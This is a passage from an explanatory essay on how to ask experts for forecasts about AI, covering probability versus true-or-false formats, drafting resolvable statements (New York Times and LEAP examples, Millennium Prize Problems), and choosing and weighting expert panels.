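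Asking for probabilities is better when there are many questions. A forecast of 25% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.56, which is bad, and an expert who often makes such forecasts will have a bad average. But there is a good reason to ask for "true" or "false" when asking only one question and wanting people to commit to their answers. Asking for the probability as well is still worthwhile.

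### Probability questions have faults of their own

A forecast given as a number may not reflect a settled belief. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as unaided machines being able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked half of the researchers how likely it was within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

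A survey can fix the number of years and ask for the milestone's probability, or fix the probability and ask for the number of years. Logically, both questions should elicit the same beliefs. A person who gives a 50% chance of the milestone within 20 years should also say that the chance will reach 50% in 20 years. But the answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years in the group given fixed years, and after 17 years in the group given fixed probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown the same kind of effect. The researchers didn't know which wording was more accurate, so they combined the two, which produced the much-quoted date of 2047.

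This also matters for true-or-false questions, because nearly all of them name a date. A statement that such machines will be possible "by 2048" resembles the wording with fixed years, which leads people to expect slower progress. In 2023, researchers who started from a fixed year would on balance have put the chance below 50%, while those who started from a probability would have put it well above 50%. Nobody seems to have tested whether "true" and "false" answers shift in the same way, but there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't.

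An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Some of the researchers estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

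Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, say they don't know why the answers differ so much but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have been forecasting when employers would replace workers, even though the instructions were to consider only whether machines could do the work.

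Some of these explanations involve real differences between the questions, so framing may not account for the whole 69-year gap. Either way, a true-or-false poll would have had the same problem, because its result would have depended on whether the statement mentioned tasks or occupations. Going by the combined forecasts, a panel in 2023 would have leaned towards "true" on whether machines would be able to do all tasks by 2070 and towards "false" on whether they would be able to do all occupations by then.

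The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples of other probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming US president. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

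The follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which had the greater effect. People who see a percentage scale may not think of going below 1%, and people who have just read about lightning and presidents may see extinction as a similar freak event. It is also unclear how much these changes would affect experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. Karger said of forecasting in this area that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

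A true-or-false question would have given a more consistent result, but only because "false" is the natural answer at both 5% and 1 in 15 million. If a decision's break-even probability lies between those two numbers, the first estimate would justify acting and the second wouldn't, and an answer of "false" doesn't help to decide whether to act.

An asker who needs an estimate of a remote risk should put the question both ways, each to a separate half of the panel, and publish both results. If the results are far apart, the asker should conclude that the panel has no stable estimate. It can also help to ask about events that would happen sooner and are neither very likely nor very unlikely, since people have more practice with chances in that range. But in the existential-risk tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, so their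 answers did little to explain why they disagreed about extinction.

### Which format suits which purpose

If there is room for only one more question after "true or false?", it should usually be "how likely?". The editor can then print the true-or-false answer in the headline and the probability beside the expert's name.

| What the asker needs | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| A quick impression of which way a few experts lean | True or false, with a sentence of explanation from each |
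| A public commitment on one dated event | True or false, plus a probability if the expert will give one |
| Advice on a decision with a known break-even point | "Is the chance above X%?", or a probability |
| Information for readers who face different decisions | A probability |
| A comparison of forecasters' accuracy over many questions | Probabilities |
| A forecast of when something will happen | Fixed years for half the panel and fixed probabilities for the other half |
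| A forecast of how large something will be | Low, middle and high estimates |
| An estimate of an unlikely but grave risk | A percentage from half the panel and "1 in X" from the other half, at several levels of severity |

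## Writing a statement that can later be judged

The resolution criteria should be ready before any expert sees the statement, and they are easiest to write in a fixed order.

Suppose an editor starts with "Self-driving taxis will have taken off by 2030". Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked a version that someone could judge. In an interview with Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote their paper, described how he broke the question down. The steps are as follows.

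1. Name the event. "Taken off" could refer to the number of cars, cities or passengers. LEAP asked about ride-hailing trips in vehicles at Level 4 or above on a scale used in the car industry. These vehicles need no human intervention while their automated features are on, though they may work only in limited conditions.
2. Choose a measure and a threshold. LEAP's measure was the percentage of US ride-hailing trips. A true-or-false question also needs a threshold, ideally at a level where informed people disagree. The median expert expected 20% of trips in 2030, so a threshold of 20% would have split the panel roughly in half. At 1%, nearly everyone would probably have answered "true".
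3. Name the source, and check that it covers the whole event. LEAP's starting figure, 0.27% of trips in late 2024, counted only Waymo, which is open about its numbers. Mayland pointed out that the final figure would also have to include companies such as Tesla, Uber and Lyft, which might not be.
4. Set a date by which the event must happen and a later date by which the judge must decide. "By 2030" is too loose, because some people take it to mean before 1 January 2030 and others before the end of that year.
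5. Name the judge and a substitute. For a question about a mathematics benchmark, LEAP relies on scores from the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI. If there are no credible scores, the Forecasting Research Institute will decide with advice from at least three experts outside the panel.
6. Decide the borderline cases. Mayland wondered whether the definition of Level 4 might change before 2030. The writer can prevent trouble by keeping the definition that applied when the experts answered. There should also be a rule for missing information, for example that the statement then counts as false, or that it drops out of the results.

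Even a carefully drafted question can be ambiguous. LEAP asked what share of their lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools, but had to leave the answers out of its analysis because forecasters had read the question in opposing ways. A simple way to test a statement is to invent four or five outcomes, including some borderline ones, and have two colleagues separately judge whether each would make the statement true. If they disagree about any of the outcomes, the statement needs more work.

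### The four New York Times statements

The rewritten versions here take "by 2030" in The New York Times's question to mean by the end of 2029.

Three of the four statements claim that AI will have caused something, with the phrases "as a result of", "led to" and "played a role in". To judge such a claim, someone has to decide what would have happened without AI, and no statistical agency publishes that. The writer can either remove the causal claim or give a panel a precise sentence to agree or disagree with.

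The first statement was that US unemployment "will have increased significantly as a result of A.I." To an economist, "significantly" may just mean that the rise is too large to be a sampling error, which could be true of a few tenths of a percentage point. To most readers it probably means a rise that people would notice. "As a result of" leaves open the question, raised earlier, of layoffs caused by a stock-market crash. A version that can be judged is:

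> The Bureau of Labor Statistics will report an average US unemployment rate of at least 6% for October to December 2029. Most members of a panel of five labour economists will agree that the rate would have been at least one percentage point lower if employers had not used AI to do people's work.

The rate was a little over 4% when the Times asked, so a rise to 6% would be unmistakable. The last few words exclude a stock-market crash. Asking about the two sentences separately would be better still, because an expert who rejects the whole statement may doubt either the rise or its cause. LEAP avoided the problem by asking only how the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs would change from January 2025. That is much easier to judge, but the answer doesn't show whether AI was responsible.

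The second statement was that AI would "have led to a breakthrough treatment or cure for a major disease". "Breakthrough" could describe a promising molecule, a successful trial or a drug that doctors can prescribe. "Led to" could cover anything from designing the drug to helping a researcher search the literature. One possible rewrite is:

> Between 2 February 2026 and 31 December 2029, the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a new drug that it has designated a breakthrough therapy, for a disease that kills at least 100,000 people a year worldwide. Most members of a panel of five drug researchers will agree that the drug probably would not have existed by then without AI.

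The "breakthrough therapy" label is a convenient test because experts at the FDA decide which drugs get it. They award it on early evidence, so the rewritten statement also requires approval. But they have given it to hundreds of drugs, so a reader hoping for a cure might be disappointed by one that qualifies. Whoever writes the rules would also have to specify whether each type of cancer counts as a separate disease.

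Requiring approval makes "true" much less likely. LEAP, in the background to its own question about AI-discovered drugs, cited an analysis in which successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first phase of human trials to approval. Almost any drug that qualifies by 2029 must therefore have been in trials when the Times asked. An expert who expects AI to design superb drugs in 2028 should answer "false" if the statement requires approval, but might answer "true" if a good result in a mid-stage trial were enough.

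The vaguest of the four was "A.I. will have played a role in a major global security event." Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, so AI could be said to have played a role in almost any war. A stricter version would need a minimum size for the event and a minimum role for AI:

> Between 2 February 2026 and 31 December 2029, a single armed attack or cyberattack will kill at least 100 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage, and a government or United Nations inquiry will report by 30 June 2030 that an AI system chose a target or carried out part of the attack without a person's approval.

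This version could be judged false even if the event happened, because governments keep such details secret. It also leaves out a faked video that brings two countries close to war, which some of the panel may have had in mind. If the editor wants to keep the broad idea, it may be better to keep the broad wording too and let people vote later on whether the statement came true. LEAP takes this approach with a question about the overall pace of AI progress, and in December 2030 it will ask its panel which of three written scenarios best matches what has happened. The experts are then forecasting their colleagues' opinion, but the question will have an answer.

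The last statement, "Most Americans will be using A.I. chatbots at least once a day", needs the least work:

> In a survey of at least 1,000 US adults between July and December 2029, Pew Research Center will find that more than 50% say they use an AI chatbot at least once a day.

LEAP's question about AI companions is a good model. LEAP started with a July 2025 poll in which 6% of US adults reported using AI for companionship at least once a day, and asked what the same kind of survey would find later. The rules for a question about chatbot use should name a second pollster in case Pew doesn't ask about it. They should also specify whether reading an AI-written summary above search results counts, since counting it could make the share far higher.

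### "AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem"

Nobody can judge the Times's statements until 2030, but events have already tested a question from LEAP. In 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each.

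The answer would be "yes" if there were credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI had found a solution, or that people had found one and said AI had helped substantially. To decide whether the help was substantial, LEAP would ask five mathematicians in the field whether AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Without credible reports, the answer would be "no".

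The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Mayland gave 2%, 40% and 80%. His 2027 figure was lower than the median because he had looked up how the Clay Institute decides that someone has solved a problem.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) normally requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. LEAP's resolution criteria didn't mention the two-year wait. Mayland worked out that a "yes" for 2027 would require someone to publish a solution before the end of 2025, only months away, and the institute to approve it as soon as the two years were up. He therefore put the chance close to zero, however good AI might become.

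For 2030, a solution published as late as 2028 could still qualify. The biggest influence on Mayland's 40% forecast was a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. Mayland was surprised that others hadn't given this more weight, though he thought the Clay institute's fine print might reasonably have lowered their forecasts.

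The first announcement came from a different company, OpenAI, which said on 8 September 2026 that it had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 autonomous AI agents, directed by mathematicians, found a case in which the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days later, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the process for evaluating solutions was "deliberately unhurried".

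Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct.

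So AI had helped to prove the most famous of the problems more than a year before LEAP's earliest date. But the Clay Mathematics Institute did not treat the matter as closed. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that its rules came from a time when computer verification was far less developed, but said their principles remained valid. Those principles concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and a computer check of 17 million lines establishes only correctness.

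MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, now has separate columns for each problem's status at the Clay institute and its mathematical status. The Riemann hypothesis is listed as "active" at the institute and "solved" mathematically. Navier–Stokes is listed as "active" at the institute, with a mathematical status of "proposed solution".

An expert who answered "true" to the plain statement "AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem" could be right or wrong in early December 2026, depending on what the statement meant.

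| Possible meaning | Had it happened by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Someone has proved one of the conjectures with substantial help from AI | Yes, the Riemann hypothesis |
| AI has solved a problem without human help | Doubtful, since mathematicians took part in both results |
| A refereed journal has published the solution | Apparently not |
| The Clay institute has accepted the solution under its prize rules | No, and its rules make this impossible before autumn 2028 |

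LEAP's more detailed wording doesn't fully settle the matter either. It required credible reports by the Clay institute "that a solution has been found", and didn't mention the prize. The December update refers to an announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified". A lenient judge could treat that as the report LEAP asked for, which would leave the five mathematicians as the only remaining condition for a "yes" on the 2027 question. A strict judge would say that the Clay institute was repeating someone else's announcement and had made clear that more was required. Mayland assumed the strict reading, which is more natural, but his 2% will look like a bad mistake if the judge chooses the lenient one.

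The Clay institute is also an awkward choice of judge. It doesn't respond to requests to recognize a solution, so LEAP can't ask it to rule by a deadline. Its deliberations are confidential, and it can change its rules at any time. It may also award no prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit.

People can disagree about whether to credit AI or mathematicians for a result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. The Lean communities congratulated Alpöge on the Riemann proof, whereas Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI. LEAP's phrase "substantially assist" was a sensible way to avoid this dispute, but its forecasters disagreed about what the phrase meant. Those who gave high probabilities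 tended to count any meaningful acceleration of human work, while those who gave low ones tended to require a contribution that people couldn't have made alone.

Other question-writers have set different conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve...* (2024) requires an AI to settle one of the problems on its own and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035. Even a forecaster who had perfectly foreseen the events of that autumn could have chosen a date years later, because neither result was clearly the work of an AI operating independently. By contrast, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) put the question in one short sentence in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Forecasters gave it a 38% chance in November 2025, less than a year before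 OpenAI's announcement.

The events of 2026 also produced borderline cases that few people would have anticipated. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result involves a fluid with an external force acting on it. The official problem description accepts a breakdown with or without such a force, though some people might feel that the real question is about a fluid without one.

The Yang–Mills problem, which comes from quantum physics, asks for a rigorous construction of a certain kind of theory and a proof that the theory has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction in October, and a group of specialists who assessed it in November reported that it satisfied a standard set of axioms. The mass gap has not yet been proved. If a human mathematician proves it next year, LEAP's five mathematicians might say that AI has helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, but a statement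 that AI "will have solved" one doesn't specify whether such a case counts.

### The cost of precision

The rewritten New York Times statements are four times as long as the originals, and adding rules for borderline cases would make them longer still. A busy expert may read only the first line, so the extra words would help the judge but not change what the expert was predicting. An expert who reads everything takes longer, so the format loses some of its speed.

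Detailed rules can also change what a question measures. The editor who asks about the Millennium Prize Problems presumably wants to know how good AI will become at mathematics. But if the answer depends on the Clay institute's procedures, a forecaster gains more by studying those than by studying AI. Mayland found this "super satisfying", because a detail that nearly rules out an outcome lets a forecaster give an extreme probability and expect a good score. A reader could mistake his 2% for a judgement about AI, though.

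Many of the LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities cited the two-year wait, but others doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One mathematician on the panel thought that current systems could apply known techniques but showed no sign of the deep creativity required. Another expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has shown that these doubts were misplaced, at least for that problem. But if LEAP's judge takes the strict view and the 2027 answer is "no", forecasters who gave 2% will get the same score whether they thought AI was too weak or the Clay institute was too slow.

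A reasonable compromise is to show the expert a short statement and attach the rules. The statement itself should include any rule that would change many experts' answers. The two-year wait would have done so, and the possibility that someone might redefine Level 4 driving probably wouldn't. An editor running a poll today could ask about the four problems that MathWorld still lists as unsolved:

> By the end of 2030, AI will have solved another Millennium Prize Problem, whether or not the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the solution.

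The attached rules could be as short as this:

- "Another" means the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, P versus NP or Yang–Mills. A partial result doesn't count, and for Yang–Mills the AI must contribute to the proof of the mass gap.
- The full solution must be public by 31 December 2030. By 30 June 2031, either a refereed journal must have accepted it or independent experts must have confirmed a computer-checked version, including that the code states the right problem.
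- AI has "solved" the problem if at least three of five named mathematicians in the field agree that people probably could not have produced the solution by then without AI.
- If the checks are unfinished on 30 June 2031, the statement counts as false.

The expert can answer in a few seconds and look at the rules only if something seems unclear. The editor can print the short statement and put the rules online, where anyone who wants to dispute the result in 2031 can find them. A line for comments is also useful, since it lets experts explain if they answered "false" only because of one of the rules.

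## Choosing whom to ask and which answers to allow

An editor who picks a panel for its contrasting views largely determines the tally in advance. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal interviewed David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek for an article headlined "Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming? Three Economists Square Off" (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026). An editor planning such an article presumably looks for people who disagree. If one optimist, one pessimist and one person in between answer a true-or-false question, the result will be two to one, and the majority will depend on whom the editor put in the middle. The choice of panelists matters in the same way for The New York Times's panel of eight, where replacing Marcus with a third company founder could have changed the tally without anyone changing their mind. Such a panel is a good source of arguments, but its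 tally is best left out of the headline.

A tally of answers is more informative when a rule decides who is eligible. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The eligible population was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the ACL, the field's main association. Because that came to 6,323 people, readers can calculate what share replied and compare them with those who didn't.

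Eligibility rules can also bias a panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. All 272 experts had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works. This is a sensible test of knowledge, but it probably underrepresents people who think the risks are overblown, since they seldom spend two years working on them.

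Several defensible rules for choosing "AI experts" can also produce quite different panels. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 with four groups. These included participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom did no technical work and doubted large claims about easy progress; members of a Greek association of published AI researchers; and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

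### Who replies

Even a well-defined population is little help if hardly anyone answers. Michael and colleagues got usable responses from 327 people, about 5% of those eligible, and 74% of them agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field. If everyone who didn't reply disagreed, the share of all eligible people who agreed would be about 4%, and if they all agreed it would be about 99%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but a much smaller difference between those who reply and those who don't can still mislead. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly split on a statement, and 8% of those who agree with it reply, compared with 4% of those who disagree. The organizer receives 40 answers of "true" and 20 of "false", and reports that two-thirds of experts agree.

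People who care about a subject are the most likely to answer a survey about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. One precaution is to leave the subject out of the invitation. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did this for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which asked AI researchers whether machines would ever have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Only 6.2% of the people they invited took part, but nobody could have declined the invitation because the topic seemed silly.

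An organizer can also compare respondents with what is known about the population. Of the NLP researchers who replied, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members. This probably affected some results. For example, 61% of respondents in the US agreed that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, but only 31% of those in Europe did. The overall figure of 51% would presumably have been lower with a smaller share of respondents from the US.

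Open calls on social media are riskier still, because the organizer can't tell how many people saw them. Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. Of the 102 people who called themselves AI practitioners, mainly academics, they dropped about a quarter for rating their own knowledge too low to qualify. Of the 76 who remained, 33% were favourable about AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% in a Pew survey of over 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. Recruitment may explain part of the gap, but most of Loakman and Lin's respondents lived in Europe, and they answered a year later.

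### Employers and fields

People who work for AI companies have a stake in what the public believes about AI, but they may also know about research that nobody else has seen. The Delphi study had only nine experts from frontier AI companies, 4% of those who named a type of employer. This limits the influence of commercial interests, but also the panel's access to inside knowledge.

A survey's results can depend heavily on where its respondents work. Among NLP researchers, 82% of those in academia thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of those in industry. An organizer who invited only one of these groups could have reported its figure as the view of "NLP researchers."

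Employees of AI companies can be biased on questions of opinion without being bad at forecasting. According to a summary of the first LEAP results from the Forecasting Research Institute, leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than either experts or the public. This could reflect salesmanship or knowledge. A rival company announced a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem 20 months after Hassabis talked about solving one, a remark that would have been easy to dismiss as promotion. The best policy is to include a few people from AI companies, print each one's employer beside the answer, and count their answers separately as well as in the total.

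An expert's field matters most when a statement depends on knowledge outside that field. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% thought only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI, while 54% thought dozens of states and other groups would. Brandt and Segal suspect that the two sides disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power. Foreign-policy experts have no special knowledge of that, but they are much better placed to judge whether the United States and China will sign an agreement on AI, which the survey also covered.

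However, experts from different fields don't always disagree. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, a 2026 report in the Oman Observer, describes a study in which economists' expectations about AI and the economy were fairly similar to those of people in the AI industry. This offers some reassurance to an organizer who can't recruit from every relevant field. But asking both economists and engineers is still worthwhile for a question such as unemployment, because the answer depends on what AI will be able to do and on how employers and workers respond.

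### What building AI teaches about forecasting it

People who build AI know what current systems can do, which methods researchers are trying, and where those methods fail. This knowledge should help them judge a statement that a model will pass a particular test next year. It helps less with statements that hospitals will buy the model, that a government will restrict it, or that most Americans will talk to it every day.

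AI researchers' ability to see far ahead in their own field is also doubtful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the subject, notes that the median date in one series of researcher surveys moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047, in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The researchers may have learned from rapid progress. But forecasters have long placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and 2047 was 24 years away. The review leaves open whether the change came from learning or from this habit. Habit alone can't explain the series, since 2061 was more than 40 years away when the earlier results came out. Still, a forecast that moved 14 years closer in so short a time was not very firm.

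Building AI doesn't give people much practice at judging probabilities. Superforecasters have had that practice, and LEAP's panel includes 60 of them, according to Reynolds. How their accuracy compares with that of subject experts is an empirical question, but a panel can easily include a few of them.

### From two possible answers to several

A forced choice between two answers works best when they cover every possible outcome. In 2018, Pew asked 979 experts whether AI and related technology would enhance people's capacities by 2030 or allow them to deteriorate. Campus Technology's *Experts Debate Merits of AI in Education* (2018) reports that 63% thought most people would be better off. But Pew summarized the experts as predicting that AI would "amplify human effectiveness but also threaten human autonomy, agency and capabilities". An expert who expected both effects had to decide which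 was larger, and one who decided the benefits were larger gave the same answer as someone who foresaw only benefits.

A survey can ask people to take sides and still let them decline to answer. Michael and colleagues offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral one, and told people to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly. People could also say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say. These three options made up less than 20% of the responses to every question, and less than 10% for three-quarters of the questions. So organizers can offer such options without worrying that everyone will choose them, and can learn why people declined.

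In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a poll of 16 economists as *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026). According to the introduction reproduced in OODA Loop's *How 16 Top Economists Think AI Will Change the Job Market*, the panel included a Nobel laureate, academics who study AI and former government advisers. Asked whether AI would lead to net job losses, net job growth or no change, eight chose the middle answer, "no change", while five chose losses and two chose growth. OODA Loop summarized this as "only two expect more jobs", though it would have been just as accurate to write that only five expected fewer.

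One of the five, the economist Bharat Chandar, later explained his answer in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Because the question gave no date, he thought about roughly the next 50 years. He took "net job losses" to mean that a smaller share of people of prime working age would have or seek a job. He expected this mainly because AI would make people rich enough to work less, whereas most readers would probably have pictured mass layoffs.

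The middle answer was no clearer. Chandar notes that a change of exactly zero has zero probability, and thinks the eight who chose this answer probably meant a very small change or a very uncertain one. A 10% fall would surprise an economist who is confident that employment will hardly move, but not one who has no idea which way it will go. The Journal could have separated these two views by naming a year and offering "a fall of more than 2%", "a change of 2% or less", "a rise of more than 2%" and "I don't know".

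Chandar also says that his answer wasn't really a prediction. He assumed that everything except AI would continue as now, so he ignored the chance that China invades Taiwan or that a president bans data centres. His impression is that most economists do the same, while a superforecaster would try to allow for such events. He would hesitate to bet much money on his own answer. An organizer who wants a forecast should therefore tell panellists, particularly economists, to take account of everything that might happen.

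The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly sends statements to a fixed panel of prominent economists. They can strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree, or say that they are uncertain or have no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The panel considered three statements about the next ten years in May 2026, the date given in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Of the 45 members the Clark Center lists, 41 answered.

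The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the economists were uncertain whether AI would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries, while 9% agreed that it would and 25% disagreed or strongly disagreed. More of them took a position on the other two statements. About half (51%) agreed or strongly agreed that AI would harm the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 69% that it would make the returns to investment in education substantially more uncertain.

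If the panel could have answered only "true" or "false" about unemployment, and the uncertain economists had split in the same proportions as the rest, about three-quarters would have answered "false". Journalists could then have reported that most economists expected no great rise in unemployment, even though most of the panel was uncertain.

The weighting works as follows, according to Clark Center's *Methodology*. The Clark Center adds up the confidence ratings of everyone who gave a particular answer, and divides the sum by the total for everyone who responded. People who don't respond drop out of this calculation, although they count in the denominator of the unweighted results. Suppose ten economists respond to a statement:

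| Answer | Economists | Confidence of each | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 4 | 3 | 40% | 12/50 = 24% |
| Uncertain | 4 | 5 | 40% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Disagree | 2 | 9 | 20% | 18/50 = 36% |

Twice as many economists agree as disagree, yet the result leans towards disagreement when answers are weighted by confidence. This weighting improves the result only if the more confident economists know more. In the NLP survey, people who were "completely confident" in their guesses about colleagues' opinions made the largest errors, averaging 20.9 percentage points, while those who were "slightly confident" made the smallest, averaging 18.5. Guessing what colleagues think is a different skill from forecasting the economy, but this finding is little reason to give confident people's answers three times the weight.

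Weighting votes by confidence also amplifies strong opinions. pstblog (2016) analysed 7,024 earlier votes by the Chicago panel and found that economists tended to be more confident when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. Confidence was also higher for votes further from the panel's median, although 25 votes accounted for most of that pattern.

It's also unclear what a confidence rating means. A rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a 70% probability. An economist who answers "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 is presumably sure that nobody can know, and that answer counts for more in the weighted result than an "agree" from someone with a hunch. Ivan Werning of MIT attached "low confidence" to his "guesstimate" about high-skilled workers, so he was rating how likely he was to be right. Others may have been rating their knowledge of the subject. Asking for a probability would avoid the ambiguity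 and take no longer.

The panel's comments also show why an extra scale can't fix a statement that measures the wrong thing. Erik Hurst of Chicago and James Stock of Harvard both suggested that workers displaced by AI might leave the labour force, in which case they wouldn't count as unemployed. An economist who thinks so could confidently disagree with the statement on unemployment while expecting AI to destroy many jobs.

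After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked the NLP researchers to estimate what percentage of their peers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. The survey shows how wrong experts can be about their peers' views. It took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show what researchers think today.

| Statement, in brief | Average guess at agreement | Actual agreement |
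|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models gave a false impression of what researchers believed. A journalist who asked one well-informed researcher what the field thought about scaling could easily have printed that impression as fact. The actual figure of 17% measured only opinion and didn't show that the enthusiasts for scaling were wrong.

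Guesses about colleagues' answers are also used in the "surprisingly popular" method, which favours the answer that more people give than the panel predicted. But asking for these guesses roughly doubles the work, and the results are easy to misreport. On LEAP's question about the pace of AI progress, forecasters expected on average that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it revised its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to give the figure as a share of panellists. The two can differ a great deal, since a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

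### Recovering a probability from yes-or-no questions

A few yes-or-no questions about a probability can extract most of the information in it. "Is the chance at least 50%?" gives every expert the same threshold, so a "no" doesn't depend on whether they would rather risk believing hype or missing a danger. Adding "at least 10%?" and "at least 90%?" sorts the experts into four groups.

Suppose a conference host shows 20 experts the statement "AI will have solved another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030." Seventeen say the chance is at least 10%, nine say it is at least 50% and two say it is at least 90%. Subtracting each number from the one before, starting with 20, shows that three experts put the chance below 10%, eight put it at 10% or more but below 50%, seven put it at 50% or more but below 90%, and two put it at 90% or more.

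| Chance of the event | Experts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 3 | 5% |
| 10% to just under 50% | 8 | 30% |
| 50% to just under 90% | 7 | 70% |
| 90% or more | 2 | 95% |

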